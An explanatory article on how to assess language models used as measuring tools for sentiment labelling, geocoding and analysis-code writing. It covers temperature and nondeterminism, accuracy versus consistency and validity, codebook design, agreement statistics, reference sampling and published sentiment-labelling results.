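# Checking language models' answers in specialised analysis: sentiment labels, locations and analysis code

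## What the three tasks ask of a model and what reliable means

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, and products such as ChatGPT let people use it through a chat window. Researchers also use these models as measuring instruments, sending in thousands of documents with instructions and recording the output in a table as data. In *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, Karjus (2026) describes this as now often a reasonable default for many such jobs, and adds that the same model may also power the tool that writes the analysis scripts.

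Labelling the sentiment of texts is one of the most common uses of language models in specialised analysis. For example, an analyst might ask a model whether this invented post is positive, negative or neutral: "Terrified of this virus. Queued two hours for my jab and would do it again tomorrow." The model returns "negative".

Geocoding means turning a place name or description into coordinates or an entry in a place database. Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, give the example "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". Winsford and Crewe are English towns about 12 km apart. Ordinary geocoding software can find both, but place databases usually have no entry for the spot between them. A model can still return coordinates for that spot, such as 53.15° north, 2.48° west.

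The third task is writing analysis code. Suppose an analyst has a table of posts, each with a sentiment label and a district, and a second table with the average income of each district. The analyst asks a language model for a script that joins the two tables and fits a regression, a statistical model of how negativity varies with income. The language model returns forty lines of Python, and the script runs and produces a number.

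All three answers look finished. Whether anyone should rely on them depends partly on how the model arrived at them.

### How a model produces an answer

The prompt is everything the model receives: the instructions, any worked examples, the post itself, and whatever text the product adds out of sight. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets it out. If token $j$ has score $z_j$ and the vocabulary holds $K$ tokens, the probability that $j$ comes next is

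$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends.

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2 for "negative", 1 for "neutral" and 0 for "positive". At a temperature of 1, "negative" has a probability of 67%, so an analyst who sends the same post ten times should expect about three answers other than "negative". At 0.5 the probability rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. At zero the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

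Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which in theory should produce the same answer every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

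The engineers traced the cause to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes that order, so other users' requests can slightly change the scores. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix made processing slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

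This matters most when two labels have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several processors and models, and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A plainly furious post will therefore probably keep its label from run to run, while the label on a borderline post is more likely to change.

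The evidence that setting the temperature as low as possible improves a model's answers is weak. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested three recent models at several temperatures. Higher temperatures generally made repeated runs agree less, but without a matching drop in accuracy, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking became slightly more accurate as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. At 1.5, however, GLM-5.1 failed on 28 of 345 responses and both DeepSeek runs failed completely, largely because the output no longer followed the structured format that the software needed.

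Many current models don't let users set the temperature. Most of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note this restriction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models. An instruction to "set the temperature to zero", common in older methods sections, may now have no effect.

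The wording of an instruction also affects how well models perform. Rabanser and colleagues gave models five paraphrases of each instruction and found that success rates fell much more for some models than for others. Karjus points out that chat windows include earlier messages and hidden instructions from the provider in each new prompt, so the fortieth post in a conversation gets a different prompt from the first. For systematic labelling, Karjus recommends a separate programmed request for each text.

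### When the model can look things up or run code

A model on its own only produces text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include web access, a database or a place to run programs. In tool use, the model's output triggers one of these tools, and the software adds the result to the model's next prompt. An agent is a system that does this repeatedly to pursue a goal, with little human direction.

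For geocoding, the gain can be large. Masis and O'Connor found that the models they tested were much better at placing a described location when given the coordinates of the places mentioned than at recalling a named location's position from training. For code, the gain is that an agent can run its own script, read the error message, edit the script and try again. This can address errors that stop the script, but not silent errors, which produce wrong results without an error message.

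Tools help less with the sentiment label. A search might explain slang or a reference to last night's match, but no database holds the correct sentiment of the post about the jab.

Tools also bring in more things that can change. A place database gets new entries, a search returns different pages next month, and providers update or withdraw models. An analyst who repeats a request a year later may be using different data or a different model.

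### Four properties that "reliable" runs together

Calling a model reliable can mean at least four related things. A model can give consistent answers that are inaccurate, and even an accurate model may not be fit for a particular use.

**Accuracy** is how close the model's answers are to reference answers, which are labels, locations or results set by people or taken from records. It is usually measured as a percentage for labels and as a distance for coordinates.

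**Consistency** is how often the same request gives the same answer, right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure that makes the "or wrong" explicit. They ran each task five times, took the share of successes $\hat{p}_t$ on task $t$, and averaged over all $N$ tasks:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency when all five attempts succeed or all five fail, so a model that always fails is perfectly consistent. Three successes out of five give a score of 0.04.

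In their results, accuracy rose quickly across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, while reliability, measured as a combined score for consistency, robustness and well-judged confidence, rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks were customer-service requests and general research questions, and the newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The numbers therefore don't apply to sentiment labels from a late-2026 model, but accuracy and reliability should still be separate properties there.

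In the labelling study *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a model and human annotators each scored the sections of research articles twice. The model's two sets of scores matched more closely than the annotators' did, but the study warns against taking this as a sign of greater accuracy, since a model can reproduce the same bias on every run.

**Validity** means that the answer measures what the analyst intends to measure. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) separates sentiment, the emotional tone of a post, from stance, the writer's position on a target such as a vaccine. The post about the jab is frightened in tone but firmly in favour of vaccination. "Negative" is a defensible label for its tone, but an analyst who counts it as opposition to the vaccine records the opposite of the writer's position, and rerunning the model will not reveal the error.

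*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) describes a similar problem with submissions to consultations. Five labelling passes agreed almost perfectly, at 0.994 to 0.996 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But it was unclear whether scores from such texts could stand in for survey answers at all, because organisations write submissions in a house style that shapes what the text expresses. Consistency still matters, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats it as a precondition for validity. That seems right, because if a measure gives a different reading each time, it is hard to say what it measures.

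**Fitness for a stated use** is what an analyst ultimately needs, and nobody can judge it until the use is stated. A point 3 km from the true spot between Winsford and Crewe is accurate enough for a map of English counties, but not for working out which farm flooded. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person looks at its work, but still be unacceptable running unattended. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a study's estimates when its errors correlate with the variables under study.

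### What counts as wrong in each task

A text may have no single correct label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) argues that two careful people can label a passage differently without either making a mistake, because some texts support more than one reading. Stricter rules help only up to a point. A codebook (the written rules for assigning labels) could define as negative any post that contains a word from a fixed list. Everyone would then agree on every post, but the jab post would be negative just because it contains "terrified". The study describes this as a tension between repeatable rules and rules that capture the concept. It also notes that some texts are more ambiguous than others, so most people agree on some and disagree about the rest. A low accuracy score on sentiment can therefore reflect a poor model, a vague codebook or posts that are hard to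 label.

Coordinates are easier to mark. The distance error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the predicted and reference locations, so an analyst can tell an error of 2 km from one of 2,000 km. Choosing the reference still takes some judgement, because "midway" might refer to the straight line or the road, and someone has to pick a point to represent a whole town. But these disputes are about a few kilometres, and a much larger error is clearly wrong. Masis and O'Connor asked for a box around the described place instead of a point, which also lets them measure how much of the predicted area overlaps the true one.

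Of the three tasks, only code has a simple built-in test, which is whether the script runs without an error. Passing that test doesn't show that the script answers the analyst's question. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether poorer districts are more negative on average. The script joins the data correctly and its arithmetic is right, but it fits the regression to individual posts, so a district with 50,000 posts counts a thousand times as much as a district with 50. The result mostly describes a few large districts, which may be worth studying but isn't what the analyst asked about. Running the script again won't reveal the problem, because it will give the same number.

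### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and developers publish scores on dozens of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report these scores as if they were the ability itself, describing a good result on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". An analyst who chooses a model by its rank makes the same assumption, and also assumes that the ability will carry over to the particular posts being analysed.

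*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that set. An analyst's corpus may fall outside even the wider set.

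In an invented example, a model labels 95% of plain posts correctly and 60% of sarcastic ones. It scores about 93% on a benchmark where one post in twenty is sarcastic. The same model scores only 81% on a corpus of football fans' posts, because two in five of those are sarcastic.

Benchmark builders also don't usually choose their mix of questions to resemble anyone's corpus. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of theirs that way. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In one example from the review, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a high score would not predict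 how a model copes with awkward ones.

An average can also hide where the errors fall. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and judgements about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table problems varied less on each individual question but more from one question to the next. The 83% average would therefore overstate the models' accuracy for an analyst whose material resembles the harder table problems.

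A general score is still useful for shortlisting models. To measure accuracy on a particular corpus, Karjus suggests a small, task-specific test set labelled by experts.

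## Defining a right answer and drawing a reference sample

A test set of this kind needs reference answers, and for sentiment people have to agree on what those are before they can score a model. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write a codebook.
2. Have at least two people apply it separately to the same texts.
3. Revise it where they disagree, then try again on fresh texts.
4. Draw a random sample from the corpus and label it with the finished codebook. This is the reference sample.
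5. Keep part of the sample unseen while tuning the prompt.
6. Record the exact model version and settings, and keep the sample for the day they change.

### Writing the codebook

With a one-line definition such as "negative: the writer expresses an unpleasant emotion", labellers can handle the easy posts, but they have to decide for themselves how to label a post by a frightened person who is glad about the vaccine.

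For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers wrote codebooks with three sets of rules for each category. "Yes" rules describe what belongs, "No" rules keep out texts from neighbouring categories, and "Tricky" rules tell the labeller what to do with ambiguous ones. An invented entry for "negative towards vaccination" might read:

- **Yes:** "Regret getting the jab, wouldn't do it again."
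- **No:** "Terrified of this virus. Queued two hours for my jab and would do it again tomorrow." The fear is of the virus.
- **Tricky:** "Jab done, arm is killing me." Label this neutral, because a complaint about a side effect is not a judgement on vaccination.

Most of the political science studies the researchers replicated had not published their codebooks, so the researchers reconstructed them from the published articles, using GPT-5.5 to help draft them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar layout, with an explanation, examples, non-examples, and texts close to the boundary on either side. It recommends using real examples over descriptions of them when revising an entry.

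A codebook also needs rules for texts that fit two labels or none. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, had a model sort posts from the social network Bluesky into five categories: three international conflicts, other politics, and everything else. Their rules put a post about two conflicts under its main focus. A passing mention of a country's leader doesn't count as a post about that country's war, and the labeller must not fill in facts the post leaves out.

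### Two people, working separately

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2026) sets out a routine for the second and third steps. Research assistants independently label a first batch using draft definitions. If they agree too little, they discuss the disagreements and keep a record, then label the same batch again in a new order. Once they agree well enough, they move to a new batch, and they stop only when they reach the target on a new batch at the first attempt. New texts are needed because people can agree on the old ones just by remembering the discussion.

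Raw agreement is a poor measure of "well enough". Suppose, as an illustration, that two people label 200 posts as positive or not positive and give the same label to 180 of them. That is 90% agreement. But if each calls 85% of the posts positive, they would agree on many posts even by labelling at random. Both would say "positive" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and "not positive" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), a total of 74.5%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

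$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

If each person had called half the posts positive, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the texts. In the first example these are 0.10 and about 0.255, so alpha is also about 0.61. Alpha is more convenient with three or more labellers, or when some of them skipped texts. It can also account for the order of labels, so that "positive" against "negative" counts as a bigger disagreement than "positive" against "neutral".

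There is no agreed pass mark. Cheng and colleagues aim for a kappa of at least 0.5, above the conventional 0.4 for "moderate" agreement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that very high agreement is unrealistic for some psychological concepts, and that pushing a model's agreement past the limit set by the task may only fit it to the labellers' biases.

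### What revision gains, and what stays off the page

Cheng and colleagues tested their routine on nine labelling tasks from seven cases in management research. They developed their own guidelines for six of them, such as sorting business proposals and spotting which product attributes a review mentions. GPT-4o labelled the texts once with first-draft guidelines adapted from earlier research and once with the revised ones. The revised guidelines raised its kappa against the human labels by 0.1 to 0.5. Kappa rose most on two tasks about customer-service dialogues, where it had started below 0.1.

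Some of that gain was to be expected, because the human labels came from people who followed the revised guidelines, and a model with different instructions was likely to match them less well. The gains still show that the wording of the rules changes the model's output, which was not guaranteed. Changes to the rest of the prompt had much less effect. On the business proposals, moving the guidelines between the system instructions and the user's message made no statistically detectable difference.

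The same researchers compared "expert" with "crowd" reference labels, but both groups were research assistants. The three "experts" had helped to develop the guidelines, while the three "crowd" labellers received only the finished text. The first group agreed with each other more on all six tasks. On dialogue intent, meaning the purpose of each message, the average kappa was 0.61 in the first group and 0.23 in the second. This difference is weak evidence about the value of subject expertise. It more likely arose because much of the first group's shared understanding came from the discussions and was never written into the guidelines.

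Tai and Li (2026) describe a similar gap in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. One codebook sorts politicians' statements about European Union summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. Its creator reported an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders working from the released codebook reached about 0.43.

Like the second group, a model gets only the text. An analyst should therefore test the finished codebook by giving it to someone who missed the discussions and checking how well that person's labels agree with those of the original labellers.

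A weak reference can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. On dialogue intent, most of the models agreed more with the outsiders than with the people who had developed the guidelines. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models and the outsiders tended to make the same mistakes.

### How many texts to label

The analyst has to draw the sample at random from the corpus they will study. If someone picks texts that seem typical, the sample will include too few difficult cases and the model will look better than it is.

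For a simple random sample of $n$ texts and a measured accuracy of $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 85% accuracy on 300 texts, the margin of error is 4.0 percentage points, so the accuracy on the whole corpus is probably between 81% and 89%. With 100 texts, the margin is 7 points. Halving the 4-point margin takes four times as many texts, or 1,200.

Cheng and colleagues consider 100 to 200 documents to be usually enough. A sample of that size will reveal a bad model, but it is too small to distinguish between two good ones that differ by three points.

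Rare labels need a larger sample. If 5% of posts are angry, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 angry posts. If a model finds 12 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%.

### Keeping part of the sample unseen

Suppose an analyst tries twenty prompts on the same 300 posts and keeps the highest-scoring one. Even if all twenty were equally good, some would score higher by luck, and the analyst would pick one of those. Its score would overstate how well it does on the rest of the corpus. Changes to the codebook carry the same risk.

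Tai and Li therefore split their labelled documents into a development set for finding and fixing problems and a held-out set for measuring the result. The summit codebook had 172 development documents and 321 held-out documents. A second codebook, which sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, had 573 and 1,045.

On the development part they looked for labels that the model, Llama 3.3 70B, handled badly. For each pattern of error they read five to ten documents and sorted the disagreements into four kinds:

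- **Model error:** the written rule clearly supports the human label.
- **Reference-label problem:** the rule supports the model's label, or people gave similar texts different labels.
- **Codebook defect:** the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it.
- **Substantive question:** the codebook's concept doesn't settle the case, so someone would have to add a new criterion.

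They reworded a rule only when the same defect appeared in most of the documents they had read for that pattern. With both codebooks, the rewording reduced the targeted errors on the held-out documents. Some revisions also helped a second model, Gemma, but others did not, so an improvement found with one model needs another check before an analyst relies on it with a different one.

An overall score would have hidden some of these problems. People gave the same label to 85% of the Pakistan reports that Llama labelled as government attacks on civilians (the label's precision). But Llama gave that label to only 46% of the reports that people had put in the category (its sensitivity). A researcher counting such attacks from Llama's labels would have got roughly half the number that people found.

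### Sampling by the model's own labels

When a label is rare, an analyst can run the model first and then draw a set number of texts from each label it assigned. Kalashi and colleagues did this with 91 million Bluesky posts sorted by Gemma 4, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). One person who knew the conflicts well labelled 239 of the posts without seeing the model's answers.

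| Model's label | Precision | 95% interval | Posts where the person agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine conflict | 100% | 93.1–100% | 52 of 52 |
| Non-political | 97.4% | 86.8–99.5% | 38 of 39 |
| Other political | 96.7% | 88.8–99.1% | 59 of 61 |
| Russia–Ukraine conflict | 95.9% | 86.3–98.9% | 47 of 49 |
| Iran–US–Israel conflict | 86.8% | 72.7–94.2% | 33 of 38 |

This design gives the precision of each label directly. It does not give overall accuracy directly. The model was right on 229 of the 239 posts, or 95.8%, but the sample contains far more posts about wars than Bluesky does. To estimate accuracy on the whole corpus, the analyst multiplies each label's precision $P_k$ by $W_k$, the share of the corpus that the model gave that label, and adds up the results:

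$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k W_k P_k$$

Kalashi and colleagues got 97.1%, with an interval from 92.7% to 99.8%. The interval is wide for 239 posts because only 100 of them had the two common labels, "non-political" and "other political", which carry most of the weight in the estimate. Only one person checked the posts, so nobody knows how often a second careful reader would have disagreed.

A model can have high precision and high accuracy and still miss many texts. In an invented example, a model labels 100,000 posts and calls 5,000 of them angry. The analyst checks 100 posts from each group and finds that 90 of the "angry" ones and 98 of the others are right. The raw score is 94%, and the reweighted accuracy is 97.6% (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 98%).

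The model correctly found about 4,500 angry posts but missed about 1,900 more, which is 2% of the other 95,000, so its sensitivity is only about 70%. The 2% comes from two mistakes in a sample of 100. Allowing for chance in that figure alone, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. If missed posts matter, the analyst should devote more of the checking to the large group of posts that the model did not label angry.

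### Comparing a model with people fairly

An accuracy of 85% against human labels might be excellent or poor, depending on how well a person would score. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with a majority vote, so even a careful person would score below 100%, by an amount that depends on the task.

Researchers often deal with this by comparing the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The comparison is easy to get wrong. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres used GPT-3.5 to score how strongly Twitter users supported a protest movement, from −1 to 1. Two people scored 300 users from the same tweets as the model. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.71, while the model's scores correlated with their average at 0.88. The researchers concluded that the model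 agreed with the human consensus at least as strongly as the two people agreed with each other.

These two numbers are not on the same footing. Averaging cancels some of each coder's random error, which makes an average easier to match than one person. A fairer standard is what a third coder would reach against the same average. If all three coders have equally spread scores, and each pair correlates at $r$, the expected correlation is

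$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}} = \frac{0.71}{\sqrt{0.855}} \approx 0.77$$

The model's 0.88 is still higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.17 to 0.11.

The model's correlation was 0.72 with the first coder, about the same as between the two coders, and 0.91 with the second. The first coder may have been less careful, or the second may have interpreted the tweets more as the model did, but two coders are too few to tell which.

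Another reason for caution is that the 300 users came from data on Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement, whereas the study applied the scores to Black Lives Matter. Correlation also does not detect a constant shift, so a model that scored every user 0.3 too high could still correlate perfectly.

An analyst who has three or more human labels per text can run a formal test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test needs only a modest set of labelled examples, but the same people must label every item. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. Their software draws items at random, picks several human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. It computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats the whole process many times.

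The model passes if alpha stays within a small margin of the all-human figure in at least 95% of the repeats. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha has to stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35.3%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47.3%, though picking the best of several prompts after seeing the results tends to overstate a model's performance. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend it only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that, people agree too little to set a standard for a model to match, and an analyst needs other checks.

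Xu and colleagues try to go further and estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. A new pair of people, who had no part in making the reference labels, label the same items. On an ordered scale, the method separates near misses from errors of two steps or more, which are likelier to distort an analysis. If people make one kind of error at rate $h$ and the model at rate $m$, the method attributes this much of the model's error to the task:

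$$\frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

Using a fresh pair of labellers is a good idea, but the formula is hard to defend. If people and the model each make near misses on 20% of items, the formula attributes 10 points to the task and 10 to the model, even though the model did no worse than the people. It also ignores whether they made errors on the same items. Showing the two raw error rates side by side is more informative.

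### When the model changes

An analyst may need the reference sample again sooner than expected, because the model may change or become unavailable. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chat product in 2025, brought it back, and withdrew it again in 2026. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026) recommends recording the provider, the model version, the full prompt and settings such as temperature. The date of the run is also worth recording.

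*OLAF* also suggests keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled with a kappa of 0.6 or more. Whenever the model, prompt or settings change, the analyst runs these items again and compares the kappa and the share of items under each label. The shares matter because two models can have the same kappa but different biases. One might make as many mistakes towards "negative" as towards "positive", while its replacement makes nearly all of them towards "negative". *OLAF* is a position paper and doesn't test the procedure. A set this small will catch only large changes, so the full held-out sample is better if it is practical to run. That sample can also help to correct a study's estimates for labelling errors.

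Cheng and colleagues also identify possible replacements for the chosen model in advance. The analyst runs the chosen model and several open-weight models on the same reference sample, then uses a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the odds of matching the human label differ between models. The regression accounts for all the models having labelled the same items. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the open-weight model counts as a possible replacement. In every task where a closed model had done best, at least one open-weight model met this standard. The candidates included DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B.

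Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially with a small sample. In an invented case with 200 items, a closed model gets 160 right and an open one 148. Only the closed model is right on 26 items, and only the open one on 14. The gap is 6 points, but its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 12 points, so the open model would pass a test that checks only for a significant difference. Following the logic of Omar and colleagues' test, an analyst could instead decide beforehand how large a loss is tolerable, say 3 points, and accept the open model only if the interval rules out a larger loss.

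## How accurately models label sentiment

Published tests give a rough idea of the score to expect on a reference sample. When people agree about a text's tone, the better models of 2025 and 2026 usually match the human label about nine times in ten. They do worse on neutral and mixed texts, which people also find hard to label. The score depends on the texts and labellers as well as the model, so a figure such as 90% is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

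### Social media posts

Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, tested several late-2026 models on tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. Two people had separately labelled 5,614 sentences from the tweets. Claude Opus 5.5, given no labelled examples, matched the human label of positive, neutral or negative on 89.1% of 479 test sentences. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 88.7%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B reached 80.4%.

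These scores are for the easier sentences, because Baral and colleagues kept a sentence only if the two people agreed on whether it was positive, neutral or negative. This removed 1,704 sentences, about a third of those both people felt able to label.

Claude's 89.1% match rate on sentences that two people labelled the same way doesn't show whether it agrees with people more or less than they agree with each other. The two people agreed on 65.5% of all sentences. If Claude matched 89.1% of all those agreed sentences, it agreed with both people on about 58% of the total. On the other 34.5%, its label could match at most one of them, which adds at most 17 points to its average agreement with each person. That average would therefore be roughly between 58% and 76%, and the two people's 65.5% agreement with each other falls within that range.

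The two people also rated intensity on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. They chose the same point for only 49.5% of sentences, but one rated the sentence positive and the other negative in just 2.4%. Claude labelled a sentence positive when the reference label was negative, or the reverse, in 0.4% of the test sentences. An analyst who only needs to separate positive texts from negative ones can expect far fewer errors than one who needs to measure intensity or identify neutral texts.

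Emotion labelling is a closely related task. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared general models with encoders, smaller language models that output a label instead of text. They fine-tuned the encoders, meaning that they trained them further on labelled examples. The models sorted social media texts in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear. The score was macro-F1. For a single label, F1 combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $R$:

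$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Over ten datasets, the best systems without fine-tuning, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point (0.01) below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset. On a single dataset, either approach could score up to 22 points higher than the other. The systems without fine-tuning beat encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset by 8 to 15 points. A general model is therefore a sensible default for an analyst with no labelled data, but the gap on a particular corpus may be much larger than one point, in either direction.

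Scores also differ between general models. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested how well models detect anxiety in social media posts. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 and GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.806.

### Financial news

In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) used the Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences about companies labelled by people who know finance, and kept the 2,264 sentences on which every labeller had agreed. Four small open-weight models matched between 73.0% (Gemma 3 1B) and 92.1% (Qwen 2.5 3B) of the labels, while older methods based on word lists matched 54% to 64%. In an additional comparison, Claude performed about as well as the open-weight models.

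Two specialised models scored above 99%, but their developers had trained them on the PhraseBank itself. General models' training data may also include some of it, since the dataset dates from 2014 and researchers use it widely.

Models can be much more consistent than they are accurate. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) sent 1,350 news articles to 14 models, five times each, at a temperature of zero. Ten of the models gave the same label all five times on 90% to 98% of the articles. Measured against labels from the news service StockNewsAPI, the 14 models' accuracy ranged from 76% to 88%. The most consistent model, Gemma 3 27B, repeated its label on 98% of articles but was right on 82%, so it must have given the same wrong label all five times on at least 16%.

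A model's answer isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from the StockNewsAPI label. StockNewsAPI assigns labels by looking for keywords in the title and subtitle, while the prompt asked the models to read the whole article and predict its effect on the next day's share price. For example, if a headline read "Retailer beats forecasts" but the article warned of a terrible winter, a keyword rule would probably label it positive, while a careful reader might expect the price to fall. This may be why the tiny Gemma 3 1B had the highest accuracy, at 88%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 83% and GPT-4o at 79%.

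Megahed and colleagues also compared the labels with the market, counting "positive" as correct if the share beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on the next trading day. All 14 models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Bisharat and Hean similarly studied 221 earnings announcements from 15 large US firms and found no statistically significant link between any of their twelve main sentiment measures and the next day's return. Several of the measures were linked to how far profits had beaten or missed analysts' forecasts.

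Share prices react quickly to public news, so even a perfect label for an article's tone might not predict the next day's movement. These results therefore don't mean that the models misread the articles. An analyst who wants to use the labels to predict prices has to test separately whether they do.

### Hotel, restaurant and film reviews

Djouvas, Andreou and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Contingent Polarity Bias in Large Language Model Annotation*, compared three models with expert labels on about 23,000 sentences from hotel reviews. ChatGPT-5 labelled 25.6% of the sentences neutral, while the experts labelled 3.4% neutral. At most about 13% of ChatGPT-5's neutral labels could therefore have matched the experts' (3.4 ÷ 25.6).

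Most of the extra neutral labels seem to have replaced negative ones. ChatGPT-5 labelled 28.7% of sentences negative, against the experts' 45.4%. An analyst using it to count complaints would have missed at least 37% of them. The other two models were much closer to the experts, as Cohen's kappa for each label shows:

| Label | Gemini-3-flash | Qwen-3 | ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
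| Negative | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

All three models did badly on "neutral", so the label is probably part of the problem. But they had the same prompt and sentences, so ChatGPT-5's much stronger tendency to choose "neutral" must come from the model.

Aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies the sentiment expressed about each aspect of a text. In a restaurant review, for example, "Great food, but the waiter was rude" would be labelled "food: positive, service: negative". In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had two experts separately label 924 sentences from German reviews and then settle their differences. Gemma 3 27B, with 50 expert-labelled examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 86.3% against the final labels. Before settling their differences, the experts had agreed with each other at an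 F1 of 87.2%.

The gap was wider when the labeller also had to mark the exact words that named each aspect. Gemma scored 63.4%, compared with 72.2% agreement among the experts. Neutral was again the hardest sentiment for the models to label.

Donhauser and colleagues had Gemma label another 1,000 sentences five times at a temperature of 0.8. For aspects and sentiment alone, agreement between the five runs was 97.2%, compared with 79.0% among crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) and 63.4% among students. Two of the students had misread the instructions and marked every aspect that a review didn't mention as neutral.

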